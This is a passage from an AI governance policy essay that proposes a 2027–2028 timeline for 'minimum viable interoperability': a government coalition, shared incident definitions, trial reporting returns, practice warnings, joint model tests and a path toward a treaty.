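Camelli and de Mooij proposed that the first two Global Dialogues deliver six outputs, including a framework for evaluating frontier models, a declaration on information integrity and guidelines for AI in public services. The first Dialogue ended with a co-chairs' summary, so delivering all six by May 2027 now looks too ambitious. According to Chatham House, Costa Rica suggested a narrower goal in Geneva, "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways to test models in several languages.

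The plan below starts from that narrower goal. Each step has a sign of failure that an outsider could check.

| When | What should exist | Sign of failure | Use in a later treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March 2027 | A coalition of at least 15 governments, with a host and three years of pledges | Fewer than ten join, or one donor supplies over a third of the money | A working secretariat |
| By April 2027 | Draft definitions, a one-page return and a scale for incidents | The EU, the OECD and the network keep different definitions of a serious incident | Agreed terms |
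| May 2027, Global Dialogue in New York | The UN AI Panel's first full report, with grades of confidence and a list of missing data; support for common reporting in the governments' "common understandings" | The understandings contain only principles | A shared account of the risks |
| By September 2027 | Trial returns from 15 countries and a practice warning | Over a third of entries are blank, or the warning takes more than a day to reach every member | Evidence of which duties countries can meet |
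| From September 2027, UN review of the Global Digital Compact | A decision to keep the panel and fund it reliably | The General Assembly postpones the decision | A secure source of assessments |
| 2027, G20 summit in Manchester | Emergency contacts and a date for returns | Leaders promise only to "explore" them | A first commitment by both major powers |
| 23 November 2027, Guterres's deadline | A UN framework that uses the same definitions | No draft is in circulation, or it contradicts the Manchester Compact | The outline of a framework convention |
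| By June 2028 | A joint test of one American and one Chinese open model, by at least five institutes, including a Chinese one and two from developing countries | Scores differ by more than chance allows, and nobody can explain why | Tested protocols |
| 2028, Global Dialogue in Geneva | Returns from at least 40 countries | Neither the United States nor China provides even national totals | A base year |
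| By December 2028 | A published review by outsiders, and a decision on whether to negotiate a treaty | Governments renew the body without answering the review | A list of duties ready to become binding |

The trial returns matter more than their place in the middle of the list suggests. If officials in 15 willing countries cannot fill in a one-page form, a worldwide duty to report will not work, and the body should shorten the form before asking anyone else. A practice warning would also take little effort. Staff could send a harmless message on a Sunday night and record when each government replies.

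The coalition could survive a weak text from Manchester or a missed UN deadline, because its members would still have their own returns and warnings. Conflicting definitions would be much worse, because nobody could add up the figures in the returns. If the EU, the OECD and the network could not agree on definitions by April, the founders would do better to delay the trial returns by a few months.

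A small delegation would also have to handle the Dialogue, the review of the Global Digital Compact, the talks on a UN framework and the coalition's own work within about nine months. The secretariat could prepare one set of documents for all four. Staff should also watch a date that is not in the table, February 2029, when the terms of all 40 members of the UN AI Panel end. The first search for members opened in September, about five months before the General Assembly appointed them, so the next would have to open by September 2028. Otherwise the panel might have no members when treaty negotiators wanted its advice.

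A treaty could use 2027, the year of the returns, as its base year, as Britain's emissions targets use 1990. The practice warnings would show whether a 24-hour deadline is realistic. The treaty could refer to the latest version of the body's definitions and test protocols, so that experts could raise a compute threshold without reopening the treaty. Some parliaments would resist approving rules that others could change later. To address this, the treaty could give each country a few months to object to a revision before it took effect.

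The United States and China could participate partially by the end of 2028. At the lowest useful level, their scientists would help write the protocols. The next levels would add emergency contacts, then national totals for chips and models, then full returns. If both governments have reached only the first level by then, the reviewers should advise the other members to make reporting compulsory among themselves before worldwide negotiations on limits open.
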